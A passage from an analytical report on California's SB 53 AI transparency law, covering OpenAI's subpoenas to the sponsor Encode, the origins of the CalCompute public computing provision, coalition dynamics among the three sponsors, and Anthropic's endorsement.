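The sponsors' funding became a public issue because of a lawsuit unrelated to SB 53. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had sued the company over its move away from its original nonprofit structure. Encode, which was not a party to the case, filed an amicus brief supporting some of his arguments. OpenAI then demanded documents from Encode while SB 53 was before the Assembly. According to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025), OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August 2025, one addressed to Encode and the other to Calvin personally.

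Calvin described the experience in a thread on X on 10 October, less than two weeks after Newsom signed the bill. He said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI that had received subpoenas. Goldman names one besides Encode, a watchdog group called the Midas Project, but neither of the other two sponsors of SB 53.

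OpenAI asked for communications about SB 53. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, published the list of nine requests himself, and *OpenAI #15*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, transcribes it. Most of the requests concern Musk, Meta or its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, or a possible purchase of OpenAI. The fifth is for all of Encode's funding sources, with names, amounts and dates. The seventh is for "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", including, but not limited to, any involvement by Musk.

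Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of OpenAI's conduct here, had a connection to Encode. He was one of three evaluators on the grant round's "Freedom Track", which recommended $504,000 of Encode's $516,000. The announcement does not show how much he influenced that recommendation. Because of this connection, his commentary deserves some caution, but OpenAI itself wrote the requests.

The requests refer to "Your or ENCODE's activities", which implies that the recipient was someone other than Encode, almost certainly Calvin. Calvin described the subpoena to Encode's corporate address as asking about Encode's funders and its communications with Musk, and conceded that one might have defended OpenAI's good faith if it had stopped there. The request about SB 53 is therefore well documented for Calvin's subpoena, but it is less clear that the one addressed to Encode contained it.

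OpenAI explained the subpoena by saying that Encode had chosen to enter the lawsuit without fully disclosing its funding. Kwon said this raised "legitimate questions about what is going on" and that the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. He called subpoenas a routine part of litigation. When people pointed to the request for "all" documents on SB 53, he replied that lawyers normally start with broad language and negotiate it down. He also said the deputy was working for a firm that delivers legal papers and had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

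Encode replied that Musk did not fund it, had played no part in SB 53 and had never spoken to its staff. Calvin said that OpenAI had no right to the other material, and that Encode had filed an objection and heard nothing back. Kwon said that Calvin's lawyer denied having some of the documents and refused to respond about others, and that the period for collecting evidence had since closed. Both accounts suggest that OpenAI never got the communications about SB 53.

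Kwon's explanation accounts fairly well for the questions about Musk, which Encode's brief gave OpenAI a reason to ask, but it is much less convincing for the questions about the bill. A request limited to Musk's role in SB 53 would have served the stated purpose. Kwon wrote that OpenAI had also been asking who funded Encode's work on SB 53, which shows an interest in the campaign itself. He pointed out that the Midas Project's subpoena did not mention the bill. This could mean that OpenAI was not pursuing SB 53 in general, or that it added the request to Encode's subpoena because Calvin was one of the bill's main advocates. None of this proves that OpenAI meant to intimidate Encode, but demanding private correspondence with legislators while the bill was pending could easily have intimidated a staff of three.

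The two sides also disagreed about OpenAI's position on the bill. Kwon said the company had not opposed SB 53 and had only suggested ways to harmonise it with other rules. Calvin pointed to a letter OpenAI sent to Newsom's office during the negotiations. In it, the company asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the European Union's code of practice. Calvin argued that this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the bill's main requirements. Both could be right, since a company can accept a bill in principle while asking for an exception that would remove most of the bill's force.

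OpenAI's question about commercial rivals has a partial public answer. The fund's website lists Tallinn's grants to Encode, and he has a stake in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's competitors. He has also funded many other organisations concerned with AI risk, including some with no involvement in SB 53, and there is no evidence that he directed Encode's work on the bill or its brief in the Musk case. A full list of Encode's donors would show how much it depended on him.

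Calvin told Goldman he had waited until the bill was signed to give the details because he did not want the debate to become a story about Encode and OpenAI fighting. The San Francisco Standard had reported the subpoena in September, but its article dealt with Musk and Zuckerberg, and the request about SB 53 drew wide attention only after the bill became law.

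## How safety rules and public computing were joined in one bill

SB 53 combines rules for large AI companies with planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, though either part could work without the other. Documents from 2023 and 2024 suggest that the two parts were joined before the sponsors came together. Some supporters of SB 1047 instead described the combination roughly as a bargain in which the safety groups accepted CalCompute and Economic Security California Action accepted the safety rules.

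### Where CalCompute came from

The bargain story comes from Scott Alexander's anonymously sourced post on Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that Economic Security Project Action "came up with the idea of CalCompute" and that "apparently someone made some kind of deal" to combine the group's wish list with that of the safety advocates. The word "apparently" suggests that he had not confirmed this. The post also contains at least one known error. It put Hendrycks's equity at $20 million, but Alexander later accepted in a footnote that the Gray Swan stake was worth nowhere near that much. The figure was closer to the value of the xAI equity that Hendrycks said he had turned down.

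Wiener proposed CalCompute by name before SB 1047 existed. In September 2023 he introduced SB 294, an "intent bill", which sets out a legislator's aims and invites comment before the full text is ready. His office's press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, described CalCompute as a computing cluster for AI researchers and smaller developers, based in the state's public universities. It said that CalCompute built on Stanford's proposal for a National Research Cloud, which would give academics access to large-scale computing. TIME, which interviewed Wiener the day before he introduced the bill, also reported that it called for CalCompute. The bill was less than three pages long, so the cluster was one of only a handful of ideas in it.

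Calvin told the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2024 that Wiener approached the sponsors only after publishing the intent bill. If Calvin had the order right, CalCompute was in the bill before the economic-justice group became a sponsor.

The group could still have suggested the idea informally before September 2023. Wiener said he had consulted many experts in industry and academia before publishing the outline, and most of them are unnamed. But his release quotes two people who work on AI safety and one technology investor, and nobody from the Economic Security Project or its affiliates. The only source it gives for CalCompute is Stanford.

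Neither Olle nor Wiener appears to have confirmed Alexander's version. When Wiener introduced SB 1047, Olle thanked him for "spearheading this endeavor" in a press release, Economic Security California Action's *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024). That is weak evidence, since sponsors usually flatter the legislators who carry their bills. The description of a podcast interview with Olle, *Will Newsom Veto the AI Safety Bill?*, says that she "had a hand in" CalCompute, which could mean that she helped develop the provision or that she invented it. After the veto, Natalie Foster of Economic Security Project Action wrote in a CalMatters opinion piece (2025) that CalCompute was "hidden in the bill" and deserved continued attention.

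Alexander was therefore probably wrong about who thought of CalCompute, but he may still have been right that there was some kind of understanding. In the simplest version, Wiener wrote an outline that included both the safety rules and CalCompute, then recruited organisations that cared about one or the other. Economic Security California Action could agree to sponsor the safety rules because the bill already contained something it wanted. Wiener would have arranged this bargain by choosing the contents of the bill, and the sponsors might never have had to negotiate it with each other.

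Another provision, a pricing rule, looks more like one of the group's own priorities. As introduced in February 2024, SB 1047 would have required cloud companies and frontier developers to publish transparent prices and avoid price discrimination, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. The release on SB 294 had not mentioned such a rule. The rule has much more to do with market power than with catastrophes, and Economic Security California Action highlighted it in its own announcement. Nobody has said publicly who proposed it, and SB 53 has no equivalent.

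### Several reasons for one cluster

In 2023 Senator Scott Wiener presented CalCompute partly as a safety measure. His office said the cluster would be dedicated to research into the safe and secure development of large AI systems and would steer research towards safer practices. The original idea was thus closer to the rest of the bill than the term "public computing" suggests.

Wiener also used CalCompute to show that he was not hostile to the industry. In Albergotti's *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI* (2024), an interview for the news site Semafor, he said that similar schemes elsewhere had concentrated on academic research. He wanted CalCompute to be open to "people who are just simply building AI models", at low or no cost, so that the state would not close off innovation and competition. Wiener expected critics to accuse him of driving startups out of California, so he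 had good reason to offer startups something, whether or not any sponsor asked for it.

Economic Security California Action gave a third reason. Olle said that a handful of corporations dominated the AI market, and that technology built to serve the public could not rely on the business practices those companies had used to gain power. The group's announcement put the public cloud in its headline and treated the safety tests as secondary. In September 2025, the group's *California Assembly Passes SB 53, A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (2025) still put the cluster ahead of the safety rules, as a way to loosen the big cloud companies' hold on computing. Senator Wiener's office described it that month as "an industrial policy for AI".

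These purposes overlap, but they could lead to different clusters. One built for safety research would favour academics who test models, one built to weaken the large cloud companies would need many outside customers, and one built as industrial policy would favour Californian startups. The sponsors did not have to choose between them, because the law calls for a cluster that advances "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" AI and leaves a consortium to recommend who should use it. This vagueness probably made the provision easier for all three sponsors to support.

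The case for CalCompute rested on a large gap between companies and universities. The California Senate Judiciary Committee illustrated it with figures from a 2024 *Washington Post* article. Meta aimed to acquire 350,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised chips used to train AI models, while Stanford's natural language processing group had 68. In 2022 companies had produced 32 significant machine learning models and academics only three. The committee also quoted Fei-Fei Li's warning that the public sector lagged far behind industry. Li had opposed SB 1047 and, by the time of the committee's analysis, was co-leading Newsom's Working Group. CalCompute, unlike much else in SB 1047, could therefore appeal to people who disliked Wiener's safety rules.

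### What SB 53 says about CalCompute

SB 53 sets up a consortium in the state's Government Operations Agency to write a framework for creating a public computing cluster, but it does not create the cluster itself. SB 1047 had already been scaled back in the same way before its veto. In February 2024 the sponsors advertised a bill that would establish the cluster, but a late text of SB 1047 from the California Legislature provided only for a consortium and a report, due by 1 January 2026. The reason for the change is undocumented, but money is a likely one, since Calvin told 80,000 Hours that Wiener had cut other parts of the bill to save costs while California faced a record budget deficit.

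SB 53 kept the consortium and moved the deadline to 1 January 2027. By July 2025 it had 14 seats, divided as follows.

| Seats | Members | Appointed by |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The University of California, other academic research institutions and national laboratories | Secretary of Government Operations |
| 4 | Experts in technology and AI | Secretary of Government Operations |
| 3 | Labour organisations representing affected workers | Speaker of the Assembly |
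| 3 | Stakeholder groups, such as ethicists and consumer advocates | Senate Rules Committee |

The law guarantees labour three seats on the consortium, according to the copy in the legal database Counsel Stack. The fixed number was new. ETO's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), a copy of the spring text, lists the same kinds of members, along with staff from other state departments, but sets no number for any of them. A consortium under that version could have had one labour representative or none.

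It is unclear who asked for labour's seats. Economic Security California Action is a natural candidate because it worked on wages and employment contracts as well as AI. Wiener may also have wanted to attract unions. The Service Employees International Union had supported SB 1047, but no union appears on the California Senate Judiciary Committee's list of supporters in April 2025. The unions themselves or the Assembly's leadership may also have made the request. The seats do not amount to control, because labour and the stakeholder groups together have six of the 14 votes, and a secretary who serves the governor chooses the other eight members.

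The consortium's report must cover seven subjects, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed in July. They include the computing infrastructure California already has, the cost of building and running CalCompute, possible sources of funding, how to govern the cluster, and which users and projects it should support. The report must also recommend fair routes into technology jobs and explain how CalCompute could give priority to the existing public sector workforce. Members serve without pay, and the consortium dissolves once it has delivered the report.

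The law also limits what the consortium can recommend. CalCompute must include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", with staff to run it and help its users, so it would be hard to meet the requirement with commercial cloud credits alone. The law allows partnerships with technology companies, but the consortium's report must describe them in detail. The consortium must make reasonable efforts to place CalCompute within the University of California, which could then accept private donations for it.

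The CalCompute provisions take effect only if the legislature appropriates money for them, but the safety rules have no such condition. SB 1047 also made CalCompute depend on funding, but it required the money to come through a budget act, while SB 53 also allows another measure to provide it. CalCompute might therefore not be carried out even though it passed with the safety rules, and the sponsor that cared most about it would have to return to the legislature to ask for the money.

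### The spring version

The bill that Wiener carried through the Senate in 2025 was close to an even exchange, with whistleblower protections for the safety groups and the CalCompute consortium for the economic-justice group. Its official subject line was "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers". In his statement to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, Wiener called this a "multipronged approach" and said that innovation happens when the brightest minds "have the resources they need and the freedom to speak their minds". His statement links the two measures, though either could have been in a bill of its own.

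All three sponsors signed a joint letter, but the passage the committee quoted from it deals only with whistleblowers. In it, the sponsors say that confidentiality agreements can stop employees from reporting dangers to the government, and that dangerous behaviour by an AI company might not break any existing law, so the usual whistleblower protections would not apply. The committee's staff chose the passage, so the sponsors may have defended CalCompute elsewhere in the letter. Still, Economic Security California Action signed a detailed argument for whistleblower protections, which were fairly far from its usual work.

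This version met almost no resistance, so each measure might well have passed without the other's supporters. The pairing probably became more important in July, when Wiener added the transparency rules and business groups began to object. CalCompute was then part of a bill that the governor might veto, as he had vetoed Wiener's earlier AI bill in 2024.

Wiener later changed the emphasis of the bill's title as well. The July version still named CalCompute first, but the final subject line in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was "Artificial intelligence models: large developers", with no mention of the cluster.

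### Why groups combine their demands

Political scientists call this kind of exchange logrolling. In the classic case, two legislators each vote for the other's project. Advocacy groups have no votes, but they can trade lobbying, public support and the use of their names.

The numbers in this example are invented, not estimates for SB 53. Suppose that a safety group and an economic-justice group each value their own measure at 10 and the other's at 2. Each must spend 4 on a campaign. A measure has a 30% chance of passing if its supporters campaign alone. A single bill containing both measures has a 50% chance because it has more supporters.

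A group that campaigns alone can expect 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1, so it does better not to campaign. A group that joins the other can expect 0.5 × 12 − 4 = 2, where 12 is the value of both measures, since they pass or fail together. More generally, if the joint bill has a chance *p* of passing, campaigning is worthwhile when 12*p* is greater than 4. This requires *p* to be above one third, only slightly more than the 30% chance each group had alone. The partner does not need to be very powerful, because part of the gain comes from each group liking the other's measure a little.

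The result depends on each group mildly liking the other's measure. If each disliked the other's measure and valued it at −2, the joint campaign would be worth 0.5 × 8 − 4 = 0 to each group, so neither would gain from it. A combined bill also attracts the opponents of both measures. If they cut its chance of passing to 25%, each group could expect 0.25 × 12 − 4 = −1, no better than campaigning alone.

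CalCompute could have caused the first of these problems, since someone who fears powerful AI might not want the state to help more people build large models. But the proposal's wording gave the safety groups reasons not to worry. Wiener's early version was meant for research into safe development, and in July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still described the cluster as supporting "AI research and safety testing". Safety researchers at universities would also be among its likely users. Encode and the Secure AI Project may well have regarded CalCompute as a small benefit, though neither has described it that way.

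CalCompute needs a later appropriation, which lowers its expected value. Suppose that, once passed, it has only an even chance of being funded. It is then worth 5 to the economic-justice group, whose expected gain from the joint campaign is 0.5 × (5 + 2) − 4 = −0.5. The safety group still gains 0.5 × (10 + 1) − 4 = 1.5. On these numbers, Economic Security California Action should have refused to take part. It stayed, which suggests that it valued the safety rules more than the example assumes, thought funding was more likely, or considered the planning report worth having by itself. The group's record on SB 1047 supports the first explanation.

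When both measures are in a single bill, neither partner can get its own measure passed and then abandon the other, as can happen when groups promise to support each other's separate bills. But the bill's author can still remove one part by amendment. Wiener made many cuts to the safety rules in late summer, but CalCompute stayed in the bill.

### The single-subject rule

The California constitution limits how far groups can combine their proposals in one bill. Article IV, section 9 says that a statute may deal with only one subject, which its title must express. The rule exists largely to prevent logrolling, in which unrelated items are combined so that the bill can win a majority even when no item would win one separately.

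The courts apply the rule generously. A bill's parts can do quite different things as long as they are reasonably related to one another and to a common purpose. In *Harbor v. Deukmejian* (1987), however, the state supreme court found a violation in a bill whose many provisions had little in common beyond a connection to the state budget. It reasoned that allowing a subject as broad as "fiscal affairs" would make the rule meaningless.

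The California Legislature describes SB 53 as an act "relating to artificial intelligence", and the bill adds to three parts of state law. The safety rules go into the Business and Professions Code, CalCompute into the Government Code and the whistleblower protections into the Labor Code. All three concern the development of large AI models, though only the safety rules and the whistleblower protections regulate anyone.

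The single-subject rule probably mattered most for what it kept out of the bill. A provision on guaranteed income or tax credits would have been very hard to defend in a bill on AI. Public computing was one of the few Economic Security California Action priorities that could go in the same bill as safety rules. There is no sign that the group asked for anything else, but the rule would have made asking pointless.

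### Research on unlikely allies

Wiebke Marie Junk's *When Diversity Works* (2019) looked at lobbying coalitions on 50 policy issues in five European countries. Coalitions that combined different kinds of interests, such as businesses and citizens' groups, tended to be more successful on issues that attracted a lot of attention, but not on obscure ones. One explanation is that politicians care more about signs of broad support when many people are watching.

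This finding applies only loosely to SB 53. Its three sponsors had different aims, but all were nonprofit advocacy organisations, so they were not very diverse by that standard. The bill also attracted much less attention in spring 2025 than SB 1047 had the year before. If the European pattern holds in California, the alliance should have been more useful in 2024, when the sponsors' bill passed both houses but was vetoed.

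Geoffrey Lorenz's *Prioritized Interests* (2020) is more relevant to SB 53. Lorenz used the positions that interest groups took on several thousand bills introduced in the United States Congress between 2005 and 2014. Committees were more likely to consider a bill if its supporters represented a wide range of interests, while the number of supporters and their campaign donations seemed to matter little. But the study is about whether committees consider a bill, the stage at which most bills in Congress fail. SB 53 had no trouble getting a hearing. Its difficulties were companies' objections and the need to satisfy the governor, and the study cannot show whether a mixed group of sponsors helps with either.

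Robin Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017), a book on American social policy, suggests why such alliances might work. Phinney argues that organisations speaking for poor people can gain influence by working with unexpected partners, because legislators learn something from agreement among groups that usually differ that they don't learn from agreement among usual allies. Such an alliance was potentially useful to the safety groups, because critics could dismiss them as a small circle of people worried about science fiction, but could less easily say this of an organisation known for its work on tax credits and guaranteed income.

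All of this research is observational, and groups choose their partners and causes. They may form broad coalitions around proposals that were already popular, which would make the coalitions look more effective than they are. The studies make it plausible that Economic Security California Action's support helped SB 53, but they can't show how much.

### The argument over allies on the left

Some people who agreed with the safety groups about AI still thought it was a mistake for those groups to form a broad alliance with unions and actors. Ball, who wanted supporters to split SB 1047 into smaller bills, made this objection in *What Comes After SB 1047?* (2024).

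Ball wrote that a broad alliance "could even work", but he worried that it could turn the safety movement into "just another generic left-wing cause". He thought he had already seen signs of this when Encode Justice recruited members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. In his view, most of these actors knew little about catastrophic risk, some dismissed it, and they supported the bill because they disliked AI and would back anything that hurt it. He saw the safety movement as optimistic about technology and sceptical of large state interventions, and he thought it would lose those qualities if it came to depend on people who did not share them.

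Alexander replied in the post that told the story of the deal. He agreed that he had deep differences with socialists and didn't want to become one, but said that members of a coalition don't have to agree on everything. His example was the Second World War, in which the United States and its allies fought alongside socialists they disliked without giving up capitalism or democracy. He had once assumed that the left would never ally with people like him, but fair coverage of SB 1047 in the socialist magazines *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs* had changed his mind. He conceded that the *Jacobin* writer was not a typical socialist, having come from the effective altruism movement, to which many AI safety advocates also belong. He suspected that the left had seen safety advocates as stooges of the technology companies, and that the fight over the bill had weakened that suspicion.

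He also doubted that Ball had much to offer in return. Alexander wrote that the sponsors had already weakened SB 1047 considerably and that the companies had ignored the concessions. He thought Ball needed to show that some group of opponents would change their minds if the next bill were slightly weaker. Otherwise, he thought, safety advocates should compare what each side was offering and take the better deal.

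The two men were partly arguing about different things. Alexander treated allies as a means of passing a bill, while Ball worried about what a movement becomes after years of working with them. One law cannot settle Ball's question, but it does bear on Alexander's challenge, and there the evidence favours Ball. A narrower bill succeeded where SB 1047 had failed. The Chamber of Commerce still objected to the July version, but the governor, the opponent who mattered most, signed the bill.

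SB 53 also shows that the choice was less stark than either of them suggested. Wiener followed something like Ball's advice on the content of the bill while keeping a progressive group, Economic Security California Action, as a sponsor. That group was not hostile to AI in the way Ball feared. It wanted more people to be able to build AI systems, and wanted the state to pay for the computers. CalCompute was hardly a measure to "hurt AI", though an advocate who shared Ball's scepticism about state intervention might well have disliked it.

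## How the sponsors divided arguments, lobbying and allies

The three sponsors' press releases, letters and testimony show a rough division of work, though no agreement about who would do what is publicly known. The Secure AI Project led work on the most detailed written argument for the bill. Encode did much of the press work and helped bring in youth and parents' groups, while Economic Security California Action made most of the case for CalCompute. The public record does not show how they divided the private lobbying.

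### What each sponsor emphasised

On 9 July 2025, the day after Wiener added the safety rules, Encode AI issued a press release that quoted all three sponsors. The press contact had an address at the Glen Echo Group, a Washington communications firm, so Encode, which had three full-time staff, evidently had outside help. The sponsors' quotes can be compared fairly because all three were commenting on the same text at the same time.

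All three sponsors cited the governor's Working Group. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project said its report had underscored a growing consensus on transparency, Nathan Calvin of Encode said the bill built on the group's insights, and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action credited "Gov. Newsom's AI commission". It was an obvious argument to share because Newsom would decide on the bill.

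Their other arguments differed. Woodside spoke only about transparency, which he described as visibility into how developers keep their systems secure. Calvin said that the bill turned companies' voluntary commitments into law and that Californians did not have to choose between innovation and safety. Olle began with the safety rules but gave two of her four sentences to public computing, a resource she said only "a tiny handful of wealthy tech companies" now had. Encode's summary of the bill in the same release covers safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers but not CalCompute, which appears only in Olle's quotation.

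The sponsors' statements differed more when Newsom signed the bill. In the statement for Economic Security California Action, Olle first expressed hope that AI would benefit everyone and not just a few corporations and their investors, then praised CalCompute and mentioned the safety standards in half a sentence. Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder, spoke of oversight, risk and progress in a statement quoted in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

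The table compares these statements with a letter that the Secure AI Project led in July and one that Encode helped to organise in September.

| Topic | Encode | Economic Security California Action | Secure AI Project | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working Group's findings | July release and September letter | July | July, in detail | Encode AI; Assembly privacy committee |
| Companies' existing safety practices | July | Absent from Olle's statements | July | Encode AI; Assembly privacy committee |
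| Innovation | July and September | July and September, through public computing | July | Encode AI; KQED; Economic Security California Action |
| Public computing | Only in Olle's quotation in the July release | July and September, at most length | July, one paragraph | Encode AI; Economic Security California Action; Assembly privacy committee |
| Power of large companies | September letter, as a lesson from social media | July and September, as control of computing | Absent from the July letter | Encode AI; Economic Security California Action |
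| Gathering evidence about risks | Absent from the July release | Absent from Olle's statements | July | Assembly privacy committee |

Olle's emphasis on the CalCompute cluster probably reflected more than her role in the campaign, because her group had put the cluster ahead of the safety rules since the early days of SB 1047. Encode could easily have mentioned CalCompute in a single line, but did not.

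The sponsors may still have specialised to be more persuasive, with each covering what it knew best. However, swapping topics might have worked better, because legislators expect a safety group to worry about catastrophes and would have been more surprised by a warning from an organisation known for guaranteed income. Olle endorsed the safety rules but said little about the dangers.

A sponsor's silence on a subject is also poor evidence that it didn't care, because it could have left the subject to a partner that was handling it well. Press releases don't show what their writers would have given up in private to save a clause.

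### The sponsors' letters

In a joint letter from spring 2025, quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, the sponsors presented the whistleblower rules partly as a way to settle problems inside companies. They argued that an anonymous internal process would let employees raise concerns "without the government needing to get involved", and that employees needed legal protection for going to the authorities in case this failed. They named OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft as companies that already had internal processes, so the rule would only codify an emerging norm.

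The committee's staff printed only the letter's passage on whistleblowers. They had already explained the need for CalCompute in their own section, so they had a reason to leave out anything the letter said about it. The excerpt therefore doesn't show that the letter neglected public computing.

The longer letter from July was the most thorough public defence of the safety rules by any sponsor. The Assembly privacy committee attributed it to the Secure AI Project and a coalition of "technology equity" groups. The signatories matched four recommendations from the Working Group's report to duties in the bill: published safety protocols, reports on new models, reports of serious incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. They also traced one clause, cited by section number, to a sentence in the report. Whoever wrote the letter knew the text well, but a careful reader could have made these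 connections without helping to draft the bill.

The letter also contains the clearest description of SB 53 as a source of evidence, an idea that the other sponsors hardly used in public. Its signatories said that the bill aimed to address certain risks and also to "gather more evidence about" them. This answered Newsom's objection that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. It also left room for further legislation. The July text required the Attorney General to report to the legislature if smaller developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk, and the signatories pointed to this as the way to extend the rules. The safety groups could therefore defend a modest law without claiming that it was enough.

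The signatories gave CalCompute one paragraph near the end. They called it a "groundbreaking effort" that would help universities and startups, and compared it with a cluster already being set up in New York. Unlike Olle, they didn't mention the cloud companies' market power. They may have wanted to avoid offending technology firms, or they may have cared more about research. Either way, the Secure AI Project was willing to campaign for its partner's priority in a letter to legislators, as Economic Security California Action had been in April.

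### Who spoke at the hearings

Committee staff write their analyses before a hearing and do not list the witnesses, so the table relies on CalMatters' records of testimony and its transcript of the September hearing. The table leaves out the two Appropriations Committees, which deal with cost.

| Hearing in 2025 | Speakers identified for the sponsors |
|---|---|
| 25 March, Senate Governmental Organization Committee | Economic Security California Action or its national parent |
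| 8 April, Senate Judiciary Committee | None identified |
| 1 July, Assembly Judiciary Committee | Nathan Calvin, Encode |
| 16 July, Assembly privacy committee | Nathan Calvin, Encode |
| 11 September, Assembly privacy committee | Adam Billen, Encode, and Teri Olle, Economic Security California Action; Doug Subers, for the Secure AI Project, in one sentence |

Who spoke for the sponsors depended partly on what each hearing covered. The economic-justice group spoke in March, when CalCompute was half of the bill. Calvin, a lawyer, spoke in July before the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which was responsible for the whistleblower section. Other sponsors' staff may also have spoken briefly at these hearings.

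The September hearing is more revealing, because there were three sponsors and only two supporters could testify at length. Most of the bill was safety rules by then, but the two places went to one safety group and the economic-justice group. The Secure AI Project, which had led the most detailed letter two months earlier, therefore had the smallest speaking part. The sponsors may have wanted to show the committee a broad alliance, or Woodside and his colleagues at the project may have been busy or preferred to work in writing.

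### How the list of supporters grew

Besides its sponsors, the bill had 13 registered supporters in April, 35 by the privacy committee's July hearing and 51 by September. The official lists for July and September have 40 and 56 entries because they include the sponsors, with Encode listed three times under different names and the other two sponsors once each.

The table groups supporters by their names and known work. A few could go in another row. For example, the Center for Human-Compatible AI is part of the University of California, Berkeley, but its purpose places it with the AI safety organisations.

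| Type of supporter | April | July | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| Privacy, technology policy and whistleblowing | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Children, young people and parents | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Companies and investors | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Unions | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Universities | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| **Total** | **13** | **35** | **51** |

AI safety organisations made up 62% of the supporters in April but only 27% in September, although their number rose from eight to 14. Between April and July the bill gained supporters of nearly every kind, including the Service Employees International Union's California branch, the ironworkers, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and the University of California, which had its own interest in the bill as the preferred home for CalCompute. The 16 supporters added between July and September included seven groups for young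 people or parents and only one AI safety organisation, the Future of Life Institute.

Some of these allies seem to have come through particular sponsors. Economic Security California Action worked on wages and employment contracts, so it had natural links with unions and with TechEquity Action, which campaigns on the economic effects of the technology industry. The unions may also have liked the three seats the bill reserved for labour on the CalCompute consortium. But the list of allies doesn't show which sponsor recruited them.

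The lists are also a poor guide to how supporters felt about the final text. Every organisation on the July list was also on the September list, even though Wiener had cut the bill substantially in between.

The sponsors and Wiener drew on the same group of individual endorsers. Three of the five outside endorsers in Encode's July release also appeared in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September release from Senator Scott Wiener's office urging support for the bill. They were the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media and Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit. Outside endorsers rarely repeated the economic-justice group's argument. Nearly all of Wiener's eight endorsers praised transparency or safety, and only Mike Kubzansky of Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, said that the bill "democratizes AI", which was close to Olle's language.

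### From actors to parents

Encode's recruitment of allies is the best documented. On 24 September, five days before Newsom signed the bill, a coalition urged him to do so in a letter that is on Encode's website. KQED counted more than 20 technology and youth safety organisations in the coalition and described Encode as one of its "primary drivers". StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California's AI bill* named Tech Oversight California, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the Center for Digital Democracy among the signatories. All three had already registered their support by the September hearing, so the letter relied at least partly on existing allies.

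The signatories opened their letter to Newsom by saying that policymakers had failed to act when social media appeared, that a generation of young people had suffered as a result, and that the same companies were now leading the race in AI (Encode AI). They also reminded him that the bill was based on his own Working Group's recommendations.

This was an argument by analogy, since SB 53 deals with catastrophes and does almost nothing about the ordinary harms that social media or chatbots do to children. It has some force as a point about the danger of waiting, but a parent could easily come away thinking that the law would do more for children than it does.

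ParentsTogether Action (2024), a parents' advocacy group, had already made a similar argument in a September 2024 letter to Newsom about SB 1047, complaining that families were always playing catch-up with threats such as social media. The letter was on that bill's campaign website, and the group joined the SB 53 list between July and September 2025. Encode and its partners therefore had at least one parents' group from the earlier campaign that they could approach again.

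Encode's better-known effort in 2024 was recruiting more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The union is not on the July or September 2025 lists of SB 53's supporters. Actors and parents' groups could both reach people who had never heard of AI safety research. Celebrities bring attention, but SB 53 needed it less than SB 1047 had. Parents' groups were probably a better match for a quieter campaign, because they were standing organisations that could register with committees, sign letters and return the following year.

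Dean Ball complained that the actors supported the bill for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. His complaint also applies to the parents' groups, whose grievance was with the companies' past conduct. But these groups were not obviously hostile to AI itself, and they were endorsing disclosure, which even some of SB 1047's critics had recommended.

The newsletter Project Liberty credits Encode with rallying young technologists and advocates. It also repeats Politico's description of "behind-the-scenes blow-ups" during the fight over SB 53. That fight also involved AI executives, investors, Wiener and Newsom, so the phrase is not evidence that the sponsors quarreled with each other.

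### Anthropic's endorsement

On 8 September, three days after Wiener accepted the second set of cuts, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED (2025) that the company had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because the bill's precise tests could quickly become outdated. He liked SB 53's focus on disclosure and its distinction between large and small companies, but said the bill could have gone further. Wiener told the same reporter that Anthropic, unlike other companies, never left people wondering where it stood on safety.

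The sponsors had been using Anthropic's practices to argue for the bill for months. Their April letter cited Anthropic's internal reporting process, and Encode's July release listed Anthropic among the companies whose voluntary commitments the bill would codify. Anthropic made the same argument in its own letter to the Assembly privacy committee, saying that the bill would formalise what it and many competitors already did, and that without a law, companies might be tempted to weaken their safety programmes in order to compete. The excerpt the committee printed does not mention CalCompute.

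Anthropic had also influenced the bill's text before endorsing it. On 7 July it published a proposal for transparency rules that referred to a $100 million annual revenue threshold. Later that month the Assembly privacy committee cited the proposal when it added the same threshold to the definition of a large developer. Wiener later raised the figure to $500 million.

These documents show that Anthropic had contact with the legislature, but they don't show any with the sponsors. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said after the signing that the company was proud to have "worked with Senator Wiener", and Wiener's staff acknowledged its technical assistance. Encode and the Secure AI Project would have had good reasons to talk to Anthropic and may well have done so, but no public account describes such a conversation.

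The endorsement changed whom committee staff quoted when they set out the case for the bill to legislators. In April and July they quoted letters from the sponsors, but in September they quoted only Anthropic.

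## What each sponsor kept, lost and received

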